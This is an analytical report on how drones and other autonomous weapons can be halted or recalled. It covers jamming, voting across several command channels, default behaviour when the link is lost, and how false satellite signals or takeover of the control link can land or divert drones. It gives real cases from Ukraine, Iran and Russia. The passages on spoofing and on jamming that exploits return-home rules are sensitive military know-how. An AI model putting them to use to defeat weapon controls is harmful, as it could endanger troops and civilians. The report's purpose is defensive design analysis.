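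Armies respond to jamming by putting AI on board their drones. Sweijs and colleagues call the state of the airwaves the "primary driver" of such drones. Ukrainian developers have built systems that use cameras to navigate by the look of the ground, without radio or satellites. Others lock onto a target the operator has approved and steer the drone into it after the link is lost. Ukraine's TFL-1 module does this, according to Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn's *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum* (2026).

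The shift is incomplete. *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) reported in June 2026 that pilots still flew the drones by hand until the last stretch. Some weapons are more autonomous. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) reports that a Russian Molniya drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July, killing three people, and that an analysis of the wreckage found it had chosen its own target. According to the same article, the Bumblebee, a drone from former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat, can recognise and attack a target with or without a pilot, even under jamming.

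Jamming used to stop many attacks by cutting off the pilot. A drone with onboard autonomy continues its attack, and if jamming also blocks the halt order, nobody can call it back. How much this matters depends on how long the drone has left to fly before it strikes. A drone that flies at 30 metres per second and locks on from a kilometre away hits its target about 33 seconds later, so a halt order would seldom arrive in time even without jamming. A drone that searches for its own targets may fly for half an hour, long enough for a cease-fire to begin.

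Euromaidan Press argues that a jammer aimed at drones with onboard AI "has nothing left to break". The jammer cannot stop their attack, but it can still block a recall order. A drone that can fight without a link can still carry a receiver for halt orders, and receiving does not reveal its position. But an army that buys drones because they need no link may see little reason to pay for a receiver.

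An enemy that jams a halt order may be blocking the recall of a drone that is about to hit the enemy's own troops. Governments negotiating a cease-fire could therefore agree on a time for both sides to switch off their jammers, shortly before the halt orders go out. Such an agreement would not stop a militia that wants the cease-fire to fail from jamming the orders.

### Combining three channels

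Every link has some weakness, so a designer may fit several and decide how many must deliver a halt order before the weapon halts. Suppose a drone has three independent channels. On each channel, the drone misses a genuine order with probability 0.2, and the enemy succeeds in forging an order with probability 0.01.

As with two channels, obeying any one of them makes missed halts rarer and false halts more likely, and requiring all of them does the reverse. A third channel allows a compromise. If the drone needs two of the three, it misses the order when at least two channels fail:

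3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%

The same formula with 0.01 in place of 0.2 gives the chance of a false halt.

| Rule | Missed halt | False halt |
|---|---|---|
| One channel only | 20% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 0.8% | 3% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 0.03% |
| All three | 48.8% | 0.0001% |

Requiring two of three channels gives fewer missed orders and fewer false ones than relying on a single channel. Requiring all three almost rules out a forgery, but the drone misses nearly half of all genuine orders. Two of five would do better still, with 0.7 per cent missed and 0.1 per cent false, if a small drone had room for five receivers.

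Jamming may delay one copy of an order by several minutes, so a drone that needs two copies has to store the first and wait for the second. If it doesn't wait long enough, it will miss more genuine orders than the table shows. Both copies also need the same order number, or the drone might combine a copy of today's halt order with one left over from yesterday's.

### When the channels fail together

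On 5 June 2026 a Ukrainian sea drone drifted into the Romanian port of Constanța and blew itself up near an oil terminal. Nobody was hurt, because Ukraine had warned the Romanians. The boat carried a Starlink terminal and rows of other antennas, according to The Maritime Executive's *Mystery Surrounds Drone Explosion in Port of Constanta* (2026). Ukraine's navy said it lost control of the boat because of Russian electronic warfare, according to Romania Insider's *Constanța Port drone explosion* (2026). Dawn's *Drone explodes in Romanian port; Ukraine blames Russia* (2026) reports that three more drones that Ukraine had lost control of exploded off the coast.

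Neither government has explained which links failed or why the spare ones did not help. The jamming may have covered every band, or it may have disabled something all the links needed. The loss of four boats suggests that the links did not fail independently.

The figures in the table change greatly if half of each channel's failures come from causes that hit all three channels at once, such as a satellite outage or a stolen key, even if each channel is as reliable as before.

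| Rule | Missed halt | False halt |
|---|---|---|
| One channel only | 20% | 1% |
| Any one of three | 10.1% | 2% |
| Two of three | 13.1% | 0.51% |
| All three | 36.8% | 0.5% |

With these shared causes, missed halts are about 13 times as likely under the "any one" rule as they would be with independent channels, and false halts are about 5,000 times as likely under the "all three" rule. Neither a different voting rule nor more channels of the same kind can bring missed halts below 10 per cent or false halts below 0.5 per cent, because those are the probabilities of the shared causes.

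Satellites are an obvious shared cause of failure. Three radios that all connect through the same constellation count as one channel, because they all fail if it goes down. In October 2026, restrictions on American satellite services exposed how far Ukraine relied on them, according to Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (2026). Shared software is harder to spot. Three different radios may pass their messages to the same program to check the tags, and a bug in that program can reject a genuine order however it arrives. The radios may also share a power supply, or a clock that the enemy has set wrong.

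If all three channels accept orders signed with the same key, voting by requiring two copies does little against forgery, because a thief with the key can send a valid order over each channel. It also still causes missed halts. It is better to send one signed order over every available link and have the drone obey the first valid copy. If the links are independent, this cuts missed halts to 0.8 per cent. If forgery requires the stolen key, the chance of a false halt stays at 1 per cent instead of rising to 3, and threshold signatures can reduce it further. Voting between channels is worthwhile where each has its own key and key holder, or where a link is too simple to check a signature.

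The U.S. Army has its units plan a primary, alternate, contingency and emergency means of communication. The designer of a halt mechanism should check each pair of links on such a list for anything that could disable both, such as a single jammer, satellite operator, stolen key or faulty update. If a pair shares such a weakness, replacing one of the two with a different kind of link will usually help more than adding a fifth link.

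## Choosing what a weapon does when the signal is lost or doubtful

When a weapon receives no signal on any link, it follows a default rule that its designers and crew set before launch. If the default is to halt, an enemy who can't forge a halt order may still stop the weapon by cutting its links.

### Fail-safe and fail-operational

Engineers describe defaults with terms that they often leave undefined. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, list more than 20 publications that use such terms without a definition, and others that define them in conflicting ways. Their own definitions rest on the idea of a safe state, in which a system "does not pose an unreasonable risk". When something goes wrong, a system is

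- fail-safe if it stops doing its job and moves to a well-defined condition that keeps it in a safe state
- fail-degraded if it goes on doing its job below normal performance and stays safe
- fail-operational if it goes on doing its job at full performance and stays safe
- fail-unsafe if it can't maintain a safe state.

By these definitions, a drone or other weapon that keeps attacking after it loses its halt link is fail-operational only if its attacks are still acceptable when nobody can stop them. Otherwise, it is fail-unsafe.

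Each label also applies only to a stated combination of faults. A drone that flies home when it loses its command link may be fail-safe for that fault but fail-unsafe if it also loses satellite navigation and can't find home. Four possible faults, such as a lost link, lost navigation, a damaged camera and a low battery, can occur in 15 combinations, and the designer has to choose a response to each.

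A component can be fail-safe even if the whole system is not. Stolte and colleagues use the example of a car with electronic steering and two steering motors. A faulty motor goes limp, which is fail-safe for the motor. The car is fail-operational if the other motor can supply all the force steering normally needs, and fail-degraded if it can supply only enough to drive safely. A halt receiver that shuts itself down after a fault is also fail-safe as a component, but it may leave nobody able to stop the weapon.

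### Why silence is the hard case

A receiver can reject a forged order by checking its authentication tag, but it has nothing to check when no order arrives. Headquarters may have nothing to send, a hill may be blocking the signal, or an enemy may be jamming a halt order. A jammer can therefore cause a false halt if the weapon is set to stop when it receives nothing, or a missed halt if it is set to continue.

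Messages sent at regular intervals, which engineers call a heartbeat, at least show whether the link is working. American bomber crews had something similar in 1958 during "Head Start", a three-month trial that kept nuclear-armed B-52s continuously in the air. Headquarters sent the crews frequent messages that needed no answer, according to the National Security Archive. A crew that stopped hearing them could tell that something was wrong without transmitting.

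A drone should react only after it misses several heartbeats in a row. If headquarters sends one a minute and each has a 10 per cent chance of getting lost by accident, a drone that reacts to three straight misses will react needlessly on about 5 per cent of one-hour flights. Waiting for five misses cuts this to about 0.05 per cent and delays the reaction by two minutes. Real losses come in clusters, for instance when a drone flies behind a ridge, so a designer should measure them before setting the threshold.

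If the drone stops whenever the heartbeat stops, headquarters can halt it by no longer sending the heartbeat. Jamming then cannot cause a missed halt, and an enemy who wants the drone to keep fighting has to forge heartbeats, which requires the key. But anyone with a jammer can cause a false halt. If the drone keeps operating when the heartbeat stops, headquarters should encrypt its heartbeats and halt orders and make them the same length. Otherwise an enemy may be able to tell them apart and jam only the halt orders.

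### Where stopping is safe and where it is not

In a typical factory, a current flows through the emergency-stop circuit while the machine runs, so a cut wire stops the machine just as the button does. Air pressure holds a train's brakes off, so a burst pipe applies them. In both designs, losing the signal triggers a stop, because a needless stop mostly wastes time. However, a factory machine can sometimes keep running with a fault in one of its safety functions, and ZVEI, a German industry association, has published guidance on such cases.

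An airliner can't stop in mid-air, so its designers give the electronic flight controls several computers and power supplies to keep the aircraft flying if one fails.

Weapons under fire are harder to classify, because whether stopping is safe depends on what is happening around them. Stolte and colleagues make this point about automated cars, arguing that a car that pulls over after a fault is in a safe state only if other drivers can adapt to it. An air-defence battery that switches itself off during an attack poses no danger of its own, but it leaves the city exposed to incoming missiles.

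A weapon that keeps operating when its signal is lost or doubtful is less dangerous if people are on site to stop it. In 2003 the American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* points out that the operators could reach the system and disable it by hand. A software kill switch needs a working link and a program that still responds to commands.

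### The always/never problem and the bombers' turning point

Nuclear planners have faced a similar choice for decades. The political scientist Peter Feaver called it the "always/never" dilemma, according to War on the Rocks. The weapons should always work when a legitimate authority orders their use, and never otherwise. Feaver (2017) told a Senate committee in *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority* that measures that serve one demand can compromise the other. Letting lower commanders launch makes it harder for an enemy to disarm the country with a first strike, but raises the risk of an unauthorised launch. Feaver also distinguishes a system that fails safe from one that would "fail impotent", meaning it could not retaliate when ordered.

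A false halt is a failure of "always". A missed halt is close to a failure of "never", although the weapon's launch was authorised and only its continued use is not. Feaver thinks the right balance between the two changes with technology and the strategic situation, which is a reason for designers to make the default adjustable between missions.

The U.S. Air Force's 1958 *Memorandum From Chief of Staff, USAF, to the JCS* complained that warning of an attack would be poor, that decisions took too long and that nobody had authority to launch the alert force. Its solution was to brief bomber crews before take-off to turn for home at a set point on the route unless they received the "go" word. The force could then leave its vulnerable bases early without committing the country to war.

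In exchange, the Air Force had less assurance that the bombers would attack when ordered. An enemy could have made them turn back by jamming or destroying the transmitters. The checks against forged attack orders added to this risk. Time reported that a crew that received the order had to check it with base and then wait for a further confirmation. If the order, the check and the confirmation each had a 95 per cent chance of success, about 14 per cent of crews would have turned back despite a real attack order.

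The rule also protected against a missed halt only up to the turning point. After that, the default was reversed, and a crew with a confirmed order would presumably have attacked unless it heard otherwise. Headquarters could recall the bombers until they dropped their bombs, but only if the recall reached them.

### The cost threshold for stopping on silence

The rule for a crew that doubts an order also works for silence. Let q be the chance that headquarters intended a halt, given that the weapon hears nothing. Stopping is the better choice when

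q × M > (1 − q) × F, or equivalently q > F / (F + M)

where M is the cost of a missed halt and F the cost of a false one. If a false halt costs 20 and a missed halt 100, the threshold is 20/120, or one in six. At q = 5 per cent, stopping costs 19 on average and continuing costs 5. At q = 30 per cent, stopping costs 14 and continuing costs 30.

A designer can estimate M using "damage potential", which Scharre (2016) defines in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* as the harm an autonomous system could do, if it went wrong, before a person could correct it. It depends on how dangerous the task is and how long the correction takes. When the link is down, the weapon may keep operating until it runs out of ammunition or fuel, so M is much larger for a battery with a full magazine than for a drone with one warhead.

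q depends mostly on the situation when the weapon took off. The commander may know that a halt is very unlikely this week, or that negotiators expect to sign a cease-fire tonight. If hills and routine jamming cut the link as often on ordinary days as on days when headquarters orders a halt, silence is no evidence that headquarters wants one.

The chance that headquarters has ordered a halt also grows with time since the last contact. If there is a 1 per cent chance of such an order each minute, the cumulative chance passes one in six after a little over 18 minutes. The designer can therefore set a timer that lets the drone continue for 18 minutes of silence and then stops it.

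### Why the threshold fails against a clever opponent

The threshold assumes that links fail by chance, but an enemy can choose when they fail. In an example of 100 missions, headquarters wants a halt on 20, and the link fails by accident on one mission in ten. The two errors again have weights of 20 and 100.

| Default | Who jams, and when | Silent missions | Share with a halt intended | Total cost |
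|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Nobody | 10 | 20% | 160 |
| Stop | An enemy, on the 80 missions without a halt | 82 | 2.4% | 1,600 |
| Continue | Nobody | 10 | 20% | 200 |
| Continue | Someone who wants the war to go on, on the 20 missions with a halt | 28 | 71% | 2,000 |

Without jamming, stopping is slightly better than continuing, as the threshold predicts. Once the enemy jams the signal to trigger that default, silence almost never means that headquarters wants a halt, so continuing is better under the same formula. If the owner then makes continuing the default, a different attacker can jam the genuine halt orders, which makes stopping better again.

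An enemy with a jammer can also choose when to cause a false halt, and will wait until it does the most harm. A false halt may do 20 units of harm on an average day and 300 in the first hour of an enemy offensive, which raises the threshold for halting from one in six to three in four.

A designer should compare the worst an attacker could do under each default, continuing or stopping, and a commander should consider which attacker is more likely. Weapons should keep operating without a signal for longer during an offensive, when the main danger is an enemy who wants them to stop, and should stop sooner in the hours around a cease-fire, when the main danger may be a militia that wants them to keep fighting.

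### Secret and varied defaults

If the enemy doesn't know a weapon's default, it can't tell what jamming will achieve. Suppose it can jam once, either when a false halt would mean a loss of 20 or when a missed halt would mean a loss of 100. If the weapon always stops on silence, the worst loss is 20. If the default is instead chosen at random before launch, with a 5/6 chance of stopping on silence, the average loss is 16.7 whichever moment the enemy picks.

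That gain is modest, but it is larger when the two errors are equally harmful, because choosing at random then halves the worst average loss. However, an enemy who can jam at both moments causes an average loss of 33 if the weapon chooses at random, but only 20 if it always stops.

The default is also hard to keep secret. If all the drones in a fleet share one, the enemy can jam a single drone and watch what it does. If each drone chooses separately, jamming 60 drones will stop about 50 and leave about 10 attacking. The enemy can plan around those proportions, and 10 drones that keep attacking after a cease-fire could still wreck it.

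Even if the secret holds, a random default also weakens control over the weapon. Scharre argues that control over an autonomous system depends on predicting how it will behave and correcting it when it misbehaves. A lost link prevents correction, and a random default makes the system harder to predict. Troops nearby would not know whether the drones overhead were about to leave or attack.

Strategic Air Command kept a fixed rule for its bombers, which Time magazine printed, but changed the turning point with every mission. A drone fleet could vary its timers in the same way. If the owner sets them at different values between 5 and 15 minutes, four minutes of jamming stops no drones and ten minutes stops about half. The enemy has to jam for longer to stop more drones, which gives the owner time to find the jammer. By keeping a record of the settings, the owner still knows what each drone will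 do.

### Middle courses, tested against a jammer and a forger

A default can also fall between full attack and full stop.

A weapon can **cease new attacks but keep defending itself**. A jammer or forger can then interrupt an offensive, but can't leave the weapon helpless. However, an enemy who knows what triggers self-defence can provoke the weapon into firing during a cease-fire by flying something at it, then blame its owner. Designers can reduce this risk by letting the weapon fire only at incoming munitions.

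American policy makes such self-defence functions easier to build. Under the Department of Defense's 2023 directive, operator-supervised systems that defend uncrewed vehicles do not need senior review, provided that they target equipment and not people. In Breaking Defense, the analyst Zachary Kallenborn observed that this made it easier to develop an armed robot dog. However, the operator cannot step in once the link is lost, so reviewers should ask what the self-defence function does then, even where the exemption applies.

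A drone can **hold its position for a set time**. If an order has a 10 per cent chance each minute of getting through the jamming, a drone that waits 10 minutes has a 65 per cent chance of receiving it, and one that waits 20 minutes has an 88 per cent chance. A forger who can trigger only a hold gains only the length of the hold. But a circling drone uses up its battery and is an easy target. It also needs reliable position data, which the enemy may falsify, and a rule for what to do when the hold ends.

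A weapon that loses contact can be limited to **a narrower set of targets**. Under the Department of Defense's 2012 directive, semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms that lost contact could not select and attack targets that an operator had not already chosen. The 2023 directive dropped this rule, but much of its effect survives because the directive still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected.

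Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb in June 2025 came close to the 2012 rule. Operators picked the final groups of targets on screen, and the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the radio signal, according to Just Security. Russia's V2U drone, by contrast, can reportedly choose and attack targets without an operator.

A threshold based on expected harm can guide the choice of targets. If failing to hit a missile launcher in an empty field does 40 units of harm and wrongly hitting it does 20, the drone should attack unless the chance that a halt was intended exceeds two in three. For a truck in a village, with harms of 5 and 200, the threshold is only 2.4 per cent. Jamming can therefore prevent an attack on the truck but not on the launcher. A forged or replayed order can do little harm if doubtful messages can only remove targets from the list. But a cease-fire protects every target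 on the list, including those that an operator chose before the link failed.

A weapon can stop in stages. Suppose that pausing new attacks causes a loss of 2 if headquarters didn't want a halt, and prevents 90 of the 100 in harm if it did. Flying home causes a further loss of 18 in the first case and prevents the remaining 10 in harm in the second. Pausing is worthwhile once q, the probability that headquarters wants a halt, exceeds 2/92, or 2.2 per cent, while flying home is worthwhile only above 18/28, or 64 per cent. If the chance of a halt order is 1 per cent a minute, the drone should pause after just over two minutes of silence and fly home after about an hour and 40 minutes.

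A jammer can exploit the first stage by blocking the link for a few minutes at a time. The designer can limit the total time a drone spends paused on each mission, but someone who wants to defeat a cease-fire could use up that time beforehand, so commanders should be able to renew it with a signed message. After a pause, the drone can resume on its own if authenticated heartbeats return. After disarming, it should need a ground crew to rearm it, so that a stolen key alone isn't enough.

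Finally, a **suspicious order can pause the weapon but not disarm it**. The designer has to define "suspicious" narrowly, because if any garbled message caused a pause, a forger could pause the weapon without a key. The weapon should log a message with a wrong tag and otherwise ignore it. A pause makes sense when the tag is correct but something else is wrong, for example when the order has just expired, uses last month's key, or has arrived on only one of the two channels that the voting rule requires.

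The drone should stop reacting after the first such pause, as a battery should when it receives repeated forgeries. Otherwise, an enemy with enough recordings could keep it idle. The enemy could also replay an old order and then jam the drone's request for confirmation. If a pause ends without an answer, the drone should do what it would have done after the same period of silence, so that the enemy gains no more from the replay than from jamming alone.

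### Defaults for four kinds of weapon

The defaults below are starting points for an ordinary phase of a war, based on the downsides described above. The guesses behind them should be replaced with results from trials.

| Weapon | Default when the link is lost | Reason | What an enemy can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loitering munition, a drone that circles and then dives on a target | Finish a dive in its last seconds. Otherwise attack only targets already selected, for a few minutes, then fly to an empty area and disarm. | It can wait, it carries one warhead, and its loss costs little. | Waste munitions by jamming them one after another |
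| Air-defence battery | Keep firing at incoming missiles and drones. Hold fire on crewed aircraft until the crew on site decides. | A false halt can cost lives within minutes, and the crew can switch the battery off by hand. | Send crewed aircraft under cover of the jamming |
| Undersea vehicle | Continue the voyage, but attack only while a time-limited permission is valid. | Silence is normal under water. | Block the renewal so that the permission lapses |
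| Swarm | Finish attacks on selected targets, start no others, and withdraw at staggered times. | A shared mistake affects every drone at once. | Wear the swarm down by jamming for a long time |

Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American loitering munition, could pursue a selected target after losing their data link. Just Security reports that operators still piloted them for most of the flight and had to give up control only in the final dive. The munition's default behavior after losing the link therefore mattered only for a short time. The timer is much more important for a munition that searches for half an hour.

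The battery needs different defaults for the two kinds of target because the harm from a mistake differs so much. If wrongly holding fire on an incoming missile does 200 units of harm and wrongly firing at it does 50, the battery should keep firing until a halt is 80 per cent likely. If wrongly holding fire on an aircraft that may be friendly does 20 units of harm and wrongly firing at it does 150, the battery should stop once a halt is about 12 per cent likely.

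The undersea vehicle's permission works like the bombers' "go" word, except that it expires. If the chance that headquarters will want a halt is 1 per cent a day, the permission can last about 18 days under the one-in-six threshold. In a crisis, when the chance may be 1 per cent an hour, it can last only about 18 hours. The vehicle then has to come up for renewal more often, and the enemy has a chance to find it each time. A halt order may not reach the vehicle before the permission expires, so its owner should not promise another government an immediate stop.

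In a swarm, any drone that receives a signed halt order can pass it on. If each of 50 drones independently has a 10 per cent chance of receiving the order, there is a 99.5 per cent chance that at least one does. But one strong jammer may block the order from reaching any of them, and also block the links between them.

The swarm's target list also goes out of date. Just Security describes a swarm launched against a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier, but the formation scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for the tanks one by one. The directive does not accept a model of tank as a "specific target group", so a swarm that has lost its link and the original formation should not attack every tank of that type in the area.

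Crews have to be willing to accept the default, whatever it is. Feaver describes a "paradox of control", in which tighter restrictions give subordinates more reason to find workarounds that their superiors may not know about. A crew that loses three drones in a morning because the drones keep turning back under jamming will look for a way to switch the rule off. The designer can offer crews a choice of a few approved settings at launch and record which one each drone carried, so that headquarters knows what will happen when the link fails.

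## Stopping false position signals from landing or recalling drones

An enemy can also stop a drone by spoofing its satellite navigation. Most drones land, turn back or hold still when they reach certain places, so a false position signal can make them do so in the wrong place. The command link can work normally during the attack, and checks on halt orders do not help because the attacker never sends one.

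### From a false signal to a landing

1. The spoofer transmits imitation satellite signals slightly stronger than the real ones, and the drone's receiver locks onto them. According to *Drones in Distress* (2019), an attacker who wants to avoid setting off the receiver's alarms has to track the drone accurately. A cruder attacker can drown out the real signals first.
2. The spoofer gradually changes the imitations, so that the position or time the drone calculates moves away from the truth.
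3. The false position or time meets a condition in the drone's software, and the drone stops by its own rules.

A drone may land or turn around when it calculates that it has crossed a geofence, a boundary stored in its software. A return-home rule sends the drone back to its take-off point and lands it there. *Efficacy of Asynchronous GPS Spoofing Against High Volume Consumer GNSS Receivers* (2022) points out that both depend on satellite position. A false time can also stop a weapon whose permission to attack ends at a set hour.

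Spoofing can also prevent a necessary halt. A drone that has crossed a border will not turn back if it calculates that it is still on the permitted side.

### The Texas tests of 2012

The best-documented test took place at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico on 19 June 2012. Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys (2012) describe in *Drone Hack* how they attacked their own Hornet Mini, an unmodified drone of a type that police forces might use. The drone hovered about 18 metres up, 620 metres from their transmitter, and the false signals captured its receiver at once. When the signals indicated that the drone was drifting one way, the autopilot flew it the other way to compensate. When they indicated that it was rising, it dropped, and a safety pilot had to stop it from going out of control.

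The team concluded that it had controlled the drone in three dimensions for short periods. It tested one model at short range and knew exactly where the drone was. The attack exploited the rule that holds a hovering drone in place, and the team did not test a geofence or a return-home rule. But precise control is harder to achieve than a crash, and a crash is enough for an attacker who only wants a false halt. Shepard and colleagues found that making a drone crash is not difficult.

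The Hornet Mini took its height from an altimeter instead of satellite signals. But it still used the vertical speed measured from those signals to predict its next height, so false signals were able to force it down. A designer who stops using one satellite measurement therefore has to check whether another still affects the result.

### Iran's captured drone and Moscow's misplaced airports

In December 2011 Iran displayed an almost undamaged American RQ-170 surveillance drone. An Iranian engineer claimed that Iran had jammed the drone's command link, which triggered its rule to fly home on autopilot, and had then used false GPS signals to make it land in Iran.

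Shepard and colleagues call the claim highly questionable because the drone should have used encrypted military signals, which are extremely hard to imitate. Some experts suggested that Iran jammed those signals and the drone fell back on civilian ones. WNCG's *Todd Humphreys' Radionavigation Lab Demonstrates First Successful 'Spoofing' of UAVs* reports that American officials spoke of a malfunction at the time, but that neither the CIA nor the Department of Defense has explained how Iran got the drone intact. The case still points to a weakness that designers can remove, falling back on less secure signals without anyone's approval, even though it does not show that spoofing captured the RQ-170.

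From 2016, phones near the Kremlin often showed their location as Vnukovo airport, nearly 30 km away. In June 2017, the instruments of about 20 ships in the Black Sea showed them at an airport on land. The usual explanation is that the false positions were meant to stop civilian drones, which had geofences around airports and would land or stay grounded if they received an airport position. The choice of airports fits this explanation well, but Russia has not confirmed it and nobody has published a count of drones stopped this way.

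### Diverted drones in Ukraine

The clearest recent case of an enemy exploiting a built-in stop involves jamming rather than spoofing. Some Russian drones that lose their signal turn back to the last place where it was stable. In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026), an officer of Ukraine's 112th Territorial Defence Brigade says the unit jams such a drone until it turns back, stops jamming until it comes forward again, and can repeat this until the drone runs out of fuel. This is one unit's account, though the officer also showed maps on which Russian flight paths bent away from the unit's position after its jamming equipment arrived.

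Ukraine also spoofs long-range drones on a large scale. Its Pokrova system gives them false positions so they drift off course. During an attack on 5 September 2024, some drones turned back towards Russia and others headed for Belarus, according to Terzi and Khomovska (2026). A newer system, Lima, can shift a weapon's calculated position by several kilometres. Its operators told Kyiv Post that some weapons' calculated positions had been in Peru (*Kyiv Bets on Low-Cost EW 'Lima' to Spoof Russian Drones*). In most of these cases, a drone went off course because its position was wrong. It is not known how often a landing or return rule was involved.

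The counts come from different people and measure different things:

| Who supplies the figure | Period | Figure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade Systems, Lima's maker | January to March 2026 | Over 10,000 drones diverted | The seller's own count |
| Cascade Systems | 18 months to about May 2026 | 20,500 Shahed drones jammed | The seller's own count |
| Ukraine's defence ministry | January to October 2026 | Over 35,000 Shahed-type drones hit | Not broken down by method |
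| Igor Anokhin, an outside analyst | 2025 | 54,538 launched, 7,263 of which hit a target | Counts every other drone as intercepted |

Interfax-Ukraine's *Lima EW system diverts 26 Russian Kinzhal missiles since start of year* (2026) reported the first figure, and RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine develops cheaper alternative to Patriot* the second. President Zelensky said Russia launched nearly 19,000 attack drones over the winter, according to FPRI's *Better Late Than Never* (2026). If Russia launched drones at a similar rate from January to March, Lima alone would have diverted more than half of them. That share is high but not absurd, since Ukrinform's *Share of Russian drones “lost” due to EW increased to 45%* (2024) cited the Institute for the Study of War as saying that 45 per cent of Russian drones were lost to electronic warfare in late 2024.

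Official figures can't settle the matter. The defence ministry's count requires video of each hit, according to Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukraine’s Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026), and there is no such video of a drone that comes down unseen in a distant field. Air Force reports give a single total for drones "shot down/suppressed", as in Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense Forces destroy 54 Russian UAVs*. Until this spring, a drone could also disappear from the statistics when it crossed into another region, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Air Force fundamentally changes how it tracks Russian Shaheds* (2026).

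The share of Russian drones that hit a target also rose as Ukraine's spoofing expanded, from about 3 per cent in early 2025 to 17 per cent that December, according to *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026). Lima protects only some regions, so this rise does not refute its maker's claims. Ukraine has clearly diverted many drones, but the exact share is uncertain.

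A diverted drone may still be armed. Ukrainian drones entered Estonian airspace 39 times in 2026, and six fell on Estonian territory, one of them hitting a power-plant chimney (Daily Baltic, *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times*, 2026). Estonia's defence minister listed route-planning errors and Russian interference among the possible causes. Höller's *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (2026) reports that a Ukrainian official blamed Russian spoofing outright. Whatever the cause, a drone that cannot reliably determine its position should disarm before it tries to navigate anywhere.

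### Systems that take over the control link

Some counter-drone systems attack the control link rather than navigation. They identify the drone's radio protocol, impersonate its operator and send a command to land. Companies such as D-Fend and Sentrycs sell these systems and say these can bring a drone down at a chosen spot without disturbing other radio traffic.

There is little independent evidence of how often commercial systems succeed in taking over drones. In 2016 the researcher Nils Rodday showed that an outsider could take over a quadcopter of a kind sold to police, because its control link had no encryption. His demonstration proves only that the method works against a badly protected drone. The European method for testing counter-drone systems, published in 2024, covers detecting, tracking and identifying drones, but not taking them over.

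The Ukrainian officer says that for a time the unit sent Russian drones a false command to reconnect to their operator. The drones disconnected, failed to reconnect and fell.

Signed commands prevent a takeover, but they do nothing against false position signals. A takeover also requires a radio link, which a drone doesn't have if it is controlled through a fibre-optic cable or flies autonomously. False position signals may still make such a drone land away from its real home point.

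### What each defence leaves open

Encrypting military positioning signals prevents an enemy from forging them, but the enemy can still rebroadcast genuine signals with a delay. Encryption also doesn't prevent jamming, and if a jammed receiver switches to civilian signals, the drone is only as well protected as a civilian one. The receiver can still use civilian signals as a rough guide, but they should not be able to trigger a landing.

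Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, has offered **authenticated civilian signals** to everyone since July 2025. Each satellite sends a tag with its navigation data and reveals the key for checking the tag about half a minute later, too late for a forger to use it. The receiver needs a roughly correct clock, or an enemy could use keys that are already public to pass off old data as current. The tag protects the data but not the signal's travel time, so an enemy can make a satellite seem further away by rebroadcasting its genuine signal slightly late, and the tag will still be valid. The civilian GPS equivalent, Chimera, was still experimental when the United States launched a test satellite for it in August 2025.

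**Inertial navigation** works out position from the drone's own measured movements, so it needs no outside signal, but its errors grow. If the accelerometer is wrong by a constant b, the error in position after time t is about

½ × b × t²

With an accelerometer bias b of 0.01 metres per second squared, the error in the drone's inertial position is 18 metres after one minute and 1.8 km after ten. A false satellite position that jumps 5 km in a second is therefore easy to detect, but one that drifts slowly may stay within the error the drone has to tolerate. Comparing the satellite and inertial positions is also useless if the drone keeps correcting its inertial position from the satellites, because the correction absorbs the false movement. The drone needs a second inertial estimate that it corrects only from sources it trusts.

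Cameras can correct the drift, but they work poorly in fog and over open water or fresh snow. Navigating without satellites can also reduce accuracy. On 2 December 2026 Russian drones struck central Kyiv, which has one electronic barrier against satellite guidance and another against radio control. A presidential adviser, quoted in UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, said that drones using autonomous guidance were now hitting the city practically "at random". A force that intends to obey the law of war can't accept that much inaccuracy in order to resist spoofing.

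**Antenna arrays** can detect false signals by their direction, since real ones come from all over the sky. Until recently, a spoofer needed more transmitters than the array had elements, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine may have solved its Russian Kinzhal missile problem* (2026). Anokhin says more drones got through partly because Russia moved to 16-element arrays. Lima's operators say they can now hide the direction of their signals and need 32 stations to cut a missile off from its satellites. At up to 68,000 dollars each, the stations would cost up to about 2.2 million dollars. An army will pay this to protect a capital but probably not to stop a few small drones, so an array is still useful on a drone that can carry one.

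The same operators say that Lima also loads false satellite data into the receiver, which disrupts it long after the drone has flown out of range. A drone should therefore not rely on its first satellite position after an attack until another source confirms it.

**Removing geofences** prevents false position signals from triggering them. Russian programmers distribute modified software that strips the manufacturer's limits from Chinese civilian drones used at the front. A military drone doesn't need a civilian list of airports, but it does need the boundary of its own mission, so the designer has to keep that boundary and make it harder to trigger falsely.

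### Listing every condition that stops the drone

The designer should list every condition that can stop the drone, treat each one as a halt channel, and protect it as carefully as the radio order. Suppose an army buys a drone that circles for an hour over an area 20 km from its launch site and may attack vehicles there. Its list might look like this:

| What stops the drone | How an enemy could cause it | Protection |
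|---|---|---|
| A signed halt order | Steal the key | Split the key among several officers |
| Leaving the patrol area | Shift the satellite position over the boundary | Stop attacking if either the satellites or the drone's own sensors put it outside; turn back only if both do |
| Entering an airport zone on the manufacturer's list | Shift the position to an airport | Delete the list |
| Losing the link | Jam the link | Keep to selected targets for a set time before flying home |
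| Arriving home | Shift the position to the landing site, or spoof the receiver at launch so that it stores a false home | Have the crew enter the home position from a map, and let the drone land only if its camera recognises the site |
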